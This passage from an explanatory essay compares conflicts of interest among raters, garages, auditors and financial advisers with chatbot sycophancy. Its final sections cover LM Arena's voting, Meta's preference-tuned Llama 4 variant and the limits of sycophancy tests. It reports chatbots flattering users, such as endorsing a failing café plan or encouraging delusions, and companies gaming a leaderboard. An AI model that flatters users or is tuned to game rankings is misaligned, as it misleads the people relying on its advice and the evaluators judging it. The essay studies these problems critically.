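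The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American financial reform after the crisis, restricted the other services that agencies could sell to the companies they rated. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang found no evidence that the Act made corporate bond ratings more accurate. Agencies issued lower ratings and more false warnings, seemingly to protect themselves from blame, and their downgrades became less informative. Kadan and colleagues had found a similar pattern in stock analysts' ratings after the reforms of 2002 and 2003.

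Research on government debt ratings is more encouraging. Vu and colleagues found that after American and European reforms, growth in a competitor's market share had less effect on Moody's and S&P's ratings. European rules encourage issuers that want several ratings to hire at least one small agency. The United States had nine officially recognised agencies by January 2020, up from three before it relaxed its criteria in 2006.

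None of these reforms ended the issuer-pays model. In January 2021, S&P was charging governments and companies up to 7.2 basis points for most ratings, with a minimum fee of $110,000.

### Garages that pass cars to keep customers

In New York State, licensed private garages test whether cars pollute too much. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million of these tests, carried out by 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010, to see whether garages became more lenient when they had competitors nearby.

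Most of these garages also repair cars, so a loyal customer is worth far more than a test fee. Bennett and colleagues cite an estimate that servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost more than $2,200 a year, and put the typical gross margin on repairs at about 50 percent. Keeping such a customer could earn a garage about $1,100 a year in gross profit, while the test cost $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere. A garage could earn something from repairing a car it had failed, but the owner was free to take the car somewhere else.

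Garages lost customers by failing their cars. Owners whose cars failed the emissions test were 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and garages with more competitors were more likely to lose them.

The average garage had 1.6 competitors within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. Each additional competitor raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after adjustment for the car's make, model, age and mileage, the area and the year of the test. Since only 7 percent of cars failed, that increase amounts to about one in 80 failing cars. The first competitor seems to have had about three times as much effect as this average, and pass rates continued to rise until a garage had five or six competitors.

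Busy areas could have higher pass rates for innocent reasons, such as better-maintained cars, so the researchers looked at where the effect was strongest. In the table, a "nearby competitor" is one within 0.2 miles.

| Cars or garages | Change in pass rate per nearby competitor |
|---|---|
| Cars from model years 1996–2000 | +0.25 points |
| Cars from 2001 or later | About zero |
| Ordinary cars | +0.11 points |
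| Luxury cars | No significant change |
| Garages open for more than a year | +0.07 points |
| Garages open for a year or less | +0.29 points |

The best evidence of cheating is that competition helped older cars to pass, not newer ones, and the older cars were easier to cheat with. The test reads a computer in the car, and a mechanic can erase a recorded fault shortly beforehand. Erasing it also resets several indicators, which become ready again only after the car has been driven for some time. Cars from 2000 or earlier could pass with two indicators unready, but newer cars could pass with only one.

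Differences among customers support the same conclusion. Owners of luxury cars were less likely to switch garages, so a garage had less to gain from pleasing them. Competitors made no difference to the leniency of 442 facilities that had no customers to lose because they tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars.

Among garages with no competitors, new ones were stricter than established ones by nearly a percentage point. But new garages responded more strongly to competition, and the difference disappeared once they had between four and five competitors. They had good reason to worry about losing business, since 40 percent of them stopped testing within a year.

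Bennett and colleagues estimate that at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure if no garage had a competitor nearby. They caution that they can't be certain competition caused the leniency, because garages choose where to open. Nearby mechanics might also have taught each other how to cheat. Even so, location alone would not easily explain why the effect appeared for older cars but not for newer ones at the same garages.

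Fixed prices may have made the problem worse. Because the state set the price, a garage couldn't offer discounts and had to attract customers with convenience, good service or an easy pass. Bennett and colleagues compared garages on either side of the boundary between the $27 and $11 zones and found no clear difference in how they responded to competitors. But prices were fixed in both zones, so the comparison can't show what garages would do if they could set their own. They might become stricter, or they might compete on both price and leniency, as did factory auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, who could set their own prices.

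### The factory audit experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories that could cause serious pollution to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. A factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in its smoke and wastewater. Auditors needed a certificate, which they could lose for false reporting, and they couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But the regulator considered the reports so unreliable that it barely reviewed them.

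Audit prices were low enough to suggest that some auditors weren't taking measurements at all. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. Factories reported paying about 24,000 on average, and both factories and auditors said that a report could be bought for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300). A reputation for honesty was of little use with customers who wanted a cheap pass. In an earlier draft of the paper, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2012) reported that many of the auditors with the best reputations had reduced or closed their audit businesses and moved into consulting.

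Working with the regulator, the researchers divided 473 factories in and around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat into two groups at random. The 240 factories in the control group continued to hire their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- They paid auditors from a central pool. In the first year, the fee was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and leave a modest profit.
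- They sent staff from engineering colleges to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' measurements. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not when they would happen.
- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ordered back-checks at some control factories without telling the auditors. For suspended particles, a form of air pollution, the auditors had reported 93 percent of control factories as within the legal limit, but the back-checks found that 59 percent were over it. The falsified readings tended to fall just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

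| Share of particle readings at 75–100% of the legal limit | Auditors | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Factories that chose their auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Factories with an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors in the control group falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. It made the reports far more reliable within two years, though the particle readings show that some cheating continued.

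By the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms were working under both systems at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported more truthfully at factories where the new rules applied. The new system therefore improved reporting not only by attracting more honest auditors. The firms' employees knew how to measure pollution correctly, and did so more often when someone other than the factory was paying.

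The factories with assigned auditors also became cleaner. When the researchers measured pollution about six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at these factories than at the others. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties if an honest report reached the regulator. Better information reduced pollution partly because the regulator could punish factories, for example by cutting off their electricity.

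### Why nobody knows which part worked

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together at the same factories, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They added accuracy pay a year later and found evidence that it brought a further improvement. But it began at the same time for every auditor in the new system, so this evidence comes from comparing two years and is weaker than the main result. Auditors might also have improved because they had become used to the back-checks.

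A larger experiment could have separated some of the effects of the four changes. Testing every combination would have taken 16 groups, with only about 30 factories in each. Some combinations also make little sense, since nobody can pay for accuracy without checking it.

Even with enough factories, there might be no single answer, because removing one part could undo much of the benefit of the others. If an auditor received a generous fee but nobody checked the readings, a factory could still bribe him. If the regulator checked readings but factories still chose their auditors, auditors could still win work by being known as lenient. And if the regulator assigned auditors at random but let the fee fall below the cost of an audit, auditors would still have a reason to skip the measurements.

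This also helps explain why fixed prices could be harmful in New York and useful in Gujarat. New York's drivers could still choose a garage, so a fixed price pushed garages to compete in other ways, including by being lenient. Factories in Gujarat's new system could not choose their auditors, so a fixed price paid for honest work without giving auditors a reason to compete for the factories' approval.

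On 23 January 2015 the Gujarat regulator adopted random assignment of auditors and double-checking of their work, according to 3ie, a non-profit organisation that supported the study. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries or countries. Few regulators have Gujarat's legal power to make a business accept an auditor it didn't choose.

### Where the comparison with chatbots fails

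The most important difference is who gets hurt. A driver whose car wrongly passes an emissions test saves the cost of a repair, while other people breathe the fumes. The damage can be large because, according to research that Bennett and colleagues cite, the worst 5 percent of cars produce half of all vehicle emissions. But if a chatbot tells a woman that her underfunded café is a sound plan, she is usually the one who loses her savings. A government therefore has a much stronger case for overriding a driver's choice of garage than an adult's choice of advisor. The case for intervening is stronger when flattery harms someone else, such as a brother whom a user cuts off with a chatbot's encouragement.

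The driver and the woman also want different things from a verdict. If the driver gets a false pass, he has what he wanted, and telling him that the garage is lenient might make him more likely to go there. The woman may enjoy hearing that her plan is good, but she also wants the café to survive. Better information about which chatbots flatter could therefore help her, but similar information about garages would not improve emissions tests.

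Gujarat's solution relied on a regulator who wanted accurate readings and could force factories to cooperate. With a chatbot, the woman is in the position of both the factory and the regulator, since the chatbot judges her plan and she will act on the verdict. Assigning her a chatbot at random would achieve little if she could ignore it and ask another. Having someone else pay for her subscription wouldn't help either, because the company would still want her to come back.

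Back-checks are easier to adapt, but only for some kinds of advice. The engineering colleges could usually repeat a measurement within a couple of weeks, at the same chimney with the same equipment, but nobody can measure in advance whether a café will succeed. An outside tester could still check whether a chatbot mentioned that the owner's savings would run out, or whether its verdict changed when she sounded less confident. As in Gujarat, such checks would work best if the company couldn't choose the tester or predict the questions, and if poor results cost it money.

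Credit ratings suggest another possible incentive for honesty. The stronger insurers wanted S&P's stricter rating because other people would see it. A chatbot's opinion of a café plan is normally private, so a strict opinion has no such value. That could change if banks began asking for a chatbot's assessment with each loan application. Owners with good plans might then prefer a chatbot that lenders knew to be strict, but owners with weak plans would have a new reason to ask several chatbots and submit only the most favorable answer.

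## Financial advisers: disclosure, commission bans and duties of loyalty

A client who brings a bad investment plan to a financial adviser is in much the same position as the woman who shows her café plan to a chatbot. The adviser can correct the mistake or go along with it. In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) tested how advisers respond by sending them trained people who posed as clients.

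### Clients with planted mistakes

According to Schoar's statement on the research, *Middle Class Economics Forum* (2015), the shoppers made more than 250 visits to advisers in and around Boston. Half were in their thirties and half in their early fifties, and they asked how to invest retirement savings held outside an employer's plan. Some wanted to chase past returns by buying whatever had recently gone up. Others held their savings in their employer's stock. A third group already had a diversified portfolio of low-cost index funds, as a textbook would recommend. These funds copy a whole market instead of paying a manager to pick stocks.

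These portfolios can distinguish flattery from salesmanship. An adviser who only wanted to please clients would approve of all three, while one who only wanted fees would approve of the first and change the others.

| Client's portfolio | Sound advice | Pure flattery | Advice that brings in fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funds that have recently done well | Change it | Approve | Approve |
| Employer's stock | Change it | Approve | Change it |
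| Low-cost index funds | Keep it | Approve | Change it |

Mullainathan and colleagues found that advisers generally failed to correct their clients' mistakes and often reinforced those that were profitable for the advisers. They encouraged clients to chase returns and pushed actively managed funds, which charge more, even on clients who already had a diversified, low-fee portfolio. Advisers encouraged index funds in only 7.5 percent of meetings and strongly pushed active funds in half of them. If they mentioned fees at all, they usually played them down.

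The clients with index funds are the most informative because they had invested well, and an adviser trying to flatter them would have said so. Advisers contradicted them anyway, so they must have cared more about making a sale than about pleasing the client. This is mainly a payer conflict, since the fees came from selling particular funds. A chatbot company that earns nothing from fund sales has no such incentive to steer people away from index funds, but a sycophantic chatbot may also approve of clients holding their employer's stock.

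Clients' demand for agreement probably made the advisers' job easier. An adviser can win a new client by agreeing with her theory about hot funds, and Schoar worries that honest advisers struggle to compete for poorly informed clients against rivals who exaggerate.

### Advisers who believe their own advice

An adviser who recommends an expensive fund may simply think it is a good one. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, tested this by looking at how advisers invested their own money. Two Canadian firms gave them records from 1999 to 2013 covering almost 500,000 clients and the personal portfolios of 3,276 advisers.

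The advisers could recommend any company's funds, including index funds, but they had an obvious conflict of interest. According to the 2018 version of the paper, on one common type of fund the fund company typically paid a sales commission of 5 percent of the purchase, then 0.5 percent a year for as long as the client stayed. A client who invested $20,000 would generate $1,000 at once and about $100 a year afterwards, most of which the adviser kept.

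Yet they bought much the same things for themselves.

| | Clients | Advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of money in index and similar funds | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Average yearly fund charge | 2.36% | 2.43% |
| Past-year ranking of funds bought (100 is best) | 60 | 63 |
| Yearly turnover in ordinary taxable accounts | 34% | 52% |

After all fees and commissions, both groups trailed comparable market benchmarks by about 3 percent a year, so any advisers who privately knew better gave up substantial returns to hide it.

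Linnainmaa and colleagues studied more than 400 advisers who left the business, most of whom kept their accounts. These former advisers went on chasing returns and buying active funds, and their funds were as expensive as before compared with others of the same kind. This suggests that they had not bought such funds just to be able to tell clients "I own this myself". Advisers also did worse with the funds they bought only for themselves, and copying their clients' portfolios would have raised their returns by about 0.75 percentage points a year.

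Another possibility is that clients with a taste for hot funds choose advisers who share it. To test this, the researchers followed clients whose adviser had died, retired or left the industry. Before the change, about 1 percent of these clients' purchases matched those of their future adviser. Afterwards, the overlap rose more than fourfold. So advisers' beliefs influenced what clients bought, and clients' choice of adviser can't fully explain the overlap.

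This matters for regulation because a rule against conflicts of interest can't change the advice of an adviser who already follows that advice himself. The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated in 2015 that ending conflicted advice would add a percentage point a year to returns on retirement accounts. Linnainmaa and colleagues expect a smaller gain. They don't dismiss conflicts altogether, since their data cover only two firms and advisers elsewhere may be more cynical. A firm that wants to sell expensive funds might also hire people who sincerely believe in them, though these two firms barely screened anyone and left advisers' survival to the market.

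Managers at a chatbot company may also sincerely believe that return visits prove the chatbot is useful, and removing a conflict of interest would not change that belief.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

Making advisers disclose a conflict of interest is the simplest remedy, but it can make their advice more biased. Disclosure is meant to make clients discount what they hear and advisers take more care. In an experiment with jars of coins, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that advisers exaggerated more when their conflict was disclosed, and clients discounted the advice too little to make up for it.

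Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, describes the experiment in full. The 147 participants, all students, played either "estimators" or "advisors." Estimators guessed the value of six jars, which held $18.16 on average, and earned more for accurate guesses. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, then received a suggestion from an advisor who had examined it closely. Some advisors earned more if the estimator was accurate. The rest earned more if the estimator guessed too high, and in half of these cases the conflict was disclosed in large bold type directly under the suggestion.

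| | Shared interest | Conflict, hidden | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advisor's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4. Estimators became more sceptical, but the typical distance between the suggestion and their guess grew by less than $2.50, which could be due to chance. They made larger errors and earned less money, though the evidence for larger errors is stronger and the fall in earnings is only marginally significant.

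With the conflict disclosed, the average guess was almost exactly right, because everyone tended to underestimate the jars and the inflated advice offset this. But few individual guesses were close, because some estimators trusted the suggestion and others disregarded it. The tendency to underestimate also makes this an unfair test of disclosure, since an estimator who sensibly marked down a biased suggestion could move further from the right answer.

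Cain and his co-authors therefore ran a second experiment with 261 people and the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Estimators had detailed information about each house and kept the same advisor for all four, so advisors could build a reputation. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisors who shared the estimators' interest suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict $236,000, and those who had to write out their conflict by hand $255,000. This time disclosure led estimators to discount the advice significantly, and in the right direction. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that they still earned less than estimators whose advisors did not disclose their conflict.

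Advisors might exaggerate after a disclosure because they expect the listener to discount their advice and raise their suggestion to compensate, or because they feel it is acceptable to mislead a listener who has been warned. Follow-up studies gave mixed support to the first explanation, since some advisors became more restrained. The second had stronger support, because people judged biased advice to be less unethical if a disclosure came before it.

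#### Professionals behave differently from students

Undergraduates in coin-jar experiments have no professional norms to follow. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, tested real financial and medical advisers as well as lay people playing those roles. Disclosure tended to make the lay "financial advisers" more biased and the lay "doctors" less biased. Among actual professionals in both fields, it typically reduced bias. Sah suggests that disclosing a conflict reminds people how someone in their position is supposed to behave. On this account, people who think financial advisers look after themselves will do the same when playing that role, while professionals who have learned to put clients first will be reminded to do so.

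This qualification matters because the best-known evidence against disclosure comes from the kind of adviser disclosure suits least. It doesn't overturn the original finding, which a later replication cited by Sah also found, but it means that the effect of a disclosure rule depends on the culture of the firm that has to follow it. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* found that concern for their reputation stopped advisers from serving themselves, but only if they didn't have to disclose the conflict. Once they had disclosed it, everyone expected self-serving advice, and the advisers gave it.

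#### Clients who trust the advice less and follow it more

Disclosure can also put pressure on the person it is meant to protect. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes an experiment in which a man on a ferry offered passengers $5 for completing a survey. They could swap the $5 for a lottery ticket worth less on average. Only 8 percent did so without a recommendation, and 20 percent did when he recommended it. When he also disclosed that he would get a bonus if they agreed, 42 percent took the ticket.

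The passengers said they trusted him less after the admission. But they now knew that refusing would cost him money and imply that they thought he was biased, so many went along to avoid the awkwardness. A laboratory version produced the same pattern. Advisers recommended the worse of two dice games, and 81 percent of people followed the advice when the adviser disclosed the conflict of interest, compared with 52 percent when the adviser did not.

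Changing how people learned of the conflict removed most of this pressure. In a further experiment, 84 percent followed the bad advice when the adviser disclosed the conflict personally, compared with 52 percent when they heard about it from someone else. Letting people revise their choice after the adviser had left cut the figure from 88 to 50 percent. Even with these changes, about half still picked the worse game, roughly the same share as in the earlier experiment with no disclosure.

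A chatbot user is unlikely to worry about depriving the software of a bonus, so this harm probably doesn't carry over, but another might. Sah and two colleagues studied recordings of more than 250 consultations in which surgeons told men that they had early prostate cancer. Some surgeons volunteered that their profession biased them towards surgery. Seventy-one percent of their patients later had surgery, compared with 26 percent of the other surgeons' patients. That gap could have many causes, but in an experiment with an actor playing the surgeon, the same admission raised the share of viewers choosing surgery from 65 to 74 percent. Viewers took the admission as a sign of expertise. Similarly, a chatbot's admission that it can be too agreeable might make the rest of its answer seem more trustworthy.

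Disclosure may more often have no effect. The Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital, applied most of these lessons in a trial with about 1,900 patients. Before appointments, it mailed a clear disclosure letter, from the hospital rather than the doctor, to patients whose physician had received $20,000 or more from industry. In a later survey, 57 percent of recipients knew of the conflict. Recipients trusted their doctors as much as the control group did and kept just as many appointments. Among those who remembered the letter, 6 percent said it had changed their opinion of their doctor. Germany similarly required financial advisers to explain at the start of a meeting how they earn their money. Schoar saw no noticeable effect and thought advisers could too easily overwhelm clients with detail.

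Clients would benefit from having an unbiased adviser to compare with the biased one. Loewenstein and colleagues report that when people heard from only one adviser, who had a conflict of interest, they barely discounted the advice, whether or not the conflict was disclosed. They gave it less weight when a second adviser had no conflict, but only if each adviser's position was disclosed, the biased advice was obviously biased, and they received both opinions together. Users who consult a second chatbot rarely get such a comparison, because the second one may lean the same way.

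Disclosure rules can work without the client doing anything, if advisers avoid conflicts in order to have nothing to declare. Sah and Loewenstein found that some do. For this to happen, an adviser has to know about the duty to disclose before accepting the conflict, and the conflict has to be optional, as a gift from a drug company is. A chatbot maker can't easily avoid its conflict, because it comes from having customers who enjoy agreement.

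### Taking away the commission

Britain went further than disclosure. Its Retail Distribution Review, whose main rules took effect at the end of 2012, banned commissions on new advised sales of investment products to individuals. Clients now pay the adviser directly, either by settling a bill or through an agreed charge. Australia passed a similar ban in 2012.

The ban seems to have changed what advisers sold. Europe Economics, a consultancy that reviewed the rules for the British regulator in 2014, found a shift from products that had paid high commissions to those that had paid little or none, as one would expect if commissions had been steering recommendations. It isn't a controlled comparison, though, because the same reform made advisers pass harder exams, and index funds were becoming more popular in other countries too.

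The usual objection to commission bans is that they reduce access to advice. Suppose it costs an adviser £1,000 to study a client's finances and write a plan. That is 1 percent of a £100,000 portfolio but 10 percent of a £10,000 one, and a person with £10,000 who sees the price in advance will often say no. The Financial Advice Market Review, published by the Treasury and the regulator in 2016, found that the share of advice firms asking for a minimum portfolio of more than £100,000 had more than doubled since 2013, to about a third. How much the people turned away lost depends on how good the old advice was. If it resembled the advice the Boston shoppers received, some of them may be better off with a cheap index fund and no adviser.

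Schoar also worried that the ban might lead to new kinds of side payment, and that it could favour advisers who work for a fund company over independent ones, because a fund company doesn't need to pay its own staff a commission.

Like Europe's rule on separate payment for research, the ban offers little to chatbot subscribers, who already pay directly. A similar ban would be useful if chatbot makers began taking commissions on products their models recommend.

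### Making advisers loyal by law

A duty of loyalty requires advisers to serve the client's interests but doesn't restrict how they are paid. It is the core of fiduciary duty, which American law applies to registered investment advisers. Brokers have traditionally had a weaker obligation, which is to recommend investments that suit the client. If five funds would all suit a 40-year-old saving for retirement, a broker under the weaker rule could recommend the one that pays the broker best.

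In the Boston study, advisers with a fiduciary duty gave better and less biased advice than brokers. They were less likely to move people out of index funds or reinforce their mistakes. Schoar concluded that a stronger fiduciary standard was a good middle path between disclosure and a ban. But people choose which kind of adviser to become, and those who put clients first may prefer the job that requires it. The comparison therefore can't show how the duty would change a reluctant broker's advice.

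Courts in some American states hold brokers to a fiduciary duty and courts in others don't, so brokers working near each other can face different rules. In *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2019) used this variation to study sales of deferred annuities, contracts in which a saver pays an insurer now in return for income later. The duty raised the annuities' risk-adjusted return by about 0.25 percentage points a year. On $100,000 of savings that is about $250 a year, a modest gain that compounds until retirement.

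*Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (Egan, Ge and Tang, 2022) found a larger response for variable annuities, whose value depends on underlying investments. Insurers paid brokers between zero and more than 10 percent of the amount the client invested, and tended to pay more for worse products. Sales were about five times as sensitive to the broker's interests as to the investor's. In 2016 the US Department of Labor issued a rule that would have made brokers fiduciaries when they advised on retirement accounts. Sales of high-expense variable annuities then fell by 52 percent, partly because insurers offered more low-expense ones. A court struck the rule down in 2018.

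The 52 percent fall is a before-and-after result for the whole country, so other changes in the market could have contributed. Still, sellers changed their behavior before anyone had enforced the rule. A duty of loyalty can apparently affect which products a company offers, as well as what individual advisers tell clients.

Both studies concern a product for which the harm from disloyal advice can be measured in money. A lawyer can compare two annuities and ask why the broker sold the one with the higher charge and the bigger commission. Legal scholars and others have proposed a duty of loyalty for AI companies, but a court could not make that kind of comparison for flattering advice about a café or a marriage. Schoar argued that courts applying the duty should judge whether the advice was sound when the adviser gave it, and not let clients sue because the market fell. By that standard, whether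 the café survived would not matter. It would be enough that the woman had stated her savings and expected losses, and that the chatbot told her to go ahead without mentioning the gap between them.

Loyalty is also different from competence. The Canadian advisers could have sworn to treat clients as they treated themselves without changing their advice. Linnainmaa and colleagues suggest that education or licensing would do more to correct mistaken beliefs, but both have drawbacks. Regulators would have to define good advice, which narrows the client's choice, and a higher barrier to entry could make advice more expensive. Defining good investment advice is at least feasible because regulators can consult decades of returns. They would have much less evidence for defining good advice on a personal question, such as whether to forgive a brother.

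### What happens to advisers with bad records

If clients avoided bad advisers, many of these rules would be unnecessary. Financial advice is a good field in which to test whether they do, because American regulators publish each adviser's record of customer complaints, settlements and disciplinary actions, which anyone can search for free. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used these records to follow the country's advisers from 2005 to 2015.

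In one study, 7 percent of financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms more than 15 percent did. Advisers with a record were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

Employers did punish misconduct to some extent. About half of the advisers caught lost their jobs, but 44 percent of those found another in the industry within a year, so roughly 72 of every 100 either kept their jobs or were soon advising elsewhere. Those who moved tended to earn less and to join less reputable firms, which already employed more people with misconduct records.

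Egan and his co-authors think that these firms survive because clients differ. Some clients check an adviser's record, and firms with clean reputations compete for them. Others don't check, and a firm that serves mostly such clients loses little by hiring an offender and can pay him less. Misconduct was more common at firms that dealt with individuals, and in counties with more elderly people, less education and higher incomes, which fits this explanation. Reputation therefore protected the clients who checked, while advisers dismissed by the better firms went on to serve those who didn't.

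Something similar could happen with chatbots. One company might win careful users with a reputation for candour, while another does well with people who never compare answers. The second group would include many of those most at risk, such as the users whose delusions ChatGPT encouraged.

Misconduct records also cover only the worst behaviour, such as unauthorised trades or false statements about a product. Recommending an expensive fund to a client who finds it appealing is legal and does not appear in them. In Linnainmaa and colleagues' data, advisers who favoured high-cost, poorly diversified funds had, if anything, more clients than their peers.

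## Rankings, sycophancy tests and revenue models in the AI market

Public misconduct records protect only the investors who look them up, and only against the behaviour the records cover. Public rankings and sycophancy tests of chatbots have similar limits, but researchers can produce them without a new law. The best-known ranking may make sycophancy worse, however, because it scores chatbots by which answers visitors like. Companies can also change how they earn money without a new law, and users can choose a blunter chatbot personality.

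### How LM Arena turns votes into scores

On LM Arena, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. According to Contrary Research, the site reveals the models' names only after the vote and ignores votes cast later. This stops people from backing a favourite brand.

Counting wins would be unfair because some models face stronger opponents than others. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain that the site uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates skill from wins and losses and allows for the strength of each opponent. On the scale commonly used for such scores,

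chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

A lead of 100 points gives a model a 64 percent chance of winning a vote. If model A leads model B by 100 points and B leads model C by 100, A has a 76 percent chance of beating C, even if no voter has compared the two.

In April 2025 a version of Meta's Llama 4 reached second place on LM Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had labelled it "experimental", but many people assumed it was the publicly released model. The public model didn't give the expressive, emoji-filled answers they had seen on the site, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LM Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LM Arena published more than 2,000 head-to-head results, added the public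 model to the site and changed its rules.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later said it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version that could come near the top of LM Arena's rankings. In the remarks, which Willison (2025) quoted that May, he added that the released model ranked lower because it had no such tuning. He said Meta preferred to be guided by what people say they want and by their "revealed preferences", but these could also reward agreeable advice, just as LM Arena's votes do.

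LM Arena allowed some companies to test many versions of a model and publish only the best score, much as a bond issuer can publish only its best credit rating. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private versions there in the run-up to the Llama 4 release. Publishing only the best score inflates results even if the versions are equally good. If luck typically moves a score by 10 points, for example, the best of 27 identical versions will score about 20 points too high on average.

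The researchers tried this on the real site with two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Large companies also received more data on what voters like. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each got about a fifth of the site's data. When the researchers raised the share of such data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent on ArenaHard, a test whose results closely track LM Arena's. The model improved little on other tasks, so much of the gain probably came from learning what does well on the site.

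Most of these researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on LM Arena, and they disclosed this. They recommended that the site publish every score permanently and limit how many private versions a company can test at once, perhaps to three. These changes would make the ranking fairer to smaller companies, but first place would still go to the model that voters liked best. That is a poor standard for advice, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the site's users strongly favoured agreeable answers to their own invalid claims about moral or personal matters.

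### Correcting the ranking for style

The site's founders knew that voters respond to presentation as well as content. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced "style control", which estimates how much an answer's length and formatting help it win, then removes that advantage from the scores. Suppose a model wins 60 percent of votes against a rival, but its longer answers would have won it 57 percent on length alone. After the correction, its win rate would be about 53 percent. Arena, as the site is now called, reported that when it first applied the method, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

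Chen, Chiang and colleagues then studied tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, using another AI model to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative, though they lost only narrowly to very negative answers, perhaps because some visitors had asked the chatbot to insult them for fun. When the researchers corrected for tone, emojis and style together, Meta's experimental Llama 4 fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose.

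Length mattered far more than tone in these estimates, and emojis by themselves made almost no difference. Chen and colleagues caution that cheerful answers may have been better in other ways, which would make tone look more persuasive than it is.

Correcting a ranking for tone doesn't remove any advantage a model gets from agreeing with users. In the café example, the reply that called the woman's idea "inspired" would lose whatever it gained from enthusiasm, even though it correctly warned her about her savings, but the correction wouldn't affect the reply that calmly told her to go ahead. LM Arena could in principle correct for agreement too, but someone would first have to judge whether each user was right, since a model shouldn't lose points for agreeing with a correct claim.

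Arena still maintains a text ranking with style control, but its published data has had gaps. In *Text style control is out of sync*, posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, andreferretti pointed out that Gemini Flash 3.5 was in Arena's top ten but missing from the data. A maintainer then added it by hand.

### What sycophancy tests measure

Developers publish some test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported changes meant to reduce sycophancy. Ye and colleagues point out that the model was still substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT, an independent test built around personal advice. ELEPHANT checks whether a model validates users, avoids direct advice, accepts doubtful framings or endorses bad behaviour. Both claims could be correct, since a model can learn to defend facts without becoming more candid about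 personal matters such as a user's marriage.

Different sycophancy tests can put the same company's models at opposite ends of a ranking. SycEval, which checks whether a model changes its answer when a user disputes the facts, ranked Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model tested, while ELEPHANT ranked Gemini as the least.

*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) argues that combining such tests into one score could mislead people, because two models with the same score may fail for different reasons and need different remedies. Suppose chatbot A gives in to 10 percent of mistaken objections but fails to mention the main problem in 50 percent of the business plans it reviews, while chatbot B has the opposite rates. Both average 30 percent, but the woman with the café plan should choose B, and someone checking historical dates should choose A.

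Small changes to a test can also change its results. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of SycEval, cites a study in which asking "are you sure?" made models change an average of 46 percent of their answers across ten models and seven tasks. It also cites evidence that measured sycophancy changes substantially when users ask a question instead of asserting something. A developer that wanted a good score could therefore choose favourable wording. It could also train a model never to change its answers, which would be worse for users whose objections are correct.

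Automated scoring is another weak point. Researchers often use one AI model to judge another, and the audit raises the concern that they usually haven't checked whether people would judge the answers the same way. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) uses a simpler method for its 4,950 prompts, in which users give an opinion and ask the model to agree. Software looks for keywords and patterns, then gives each answer 1 for agreement, 0.5 for partial agreement or 0 for disagreement. This makes it practical to score more than a million answers per model. But the software would find little to match in the slanted café reply, which encouraged the woman without saying she was right.

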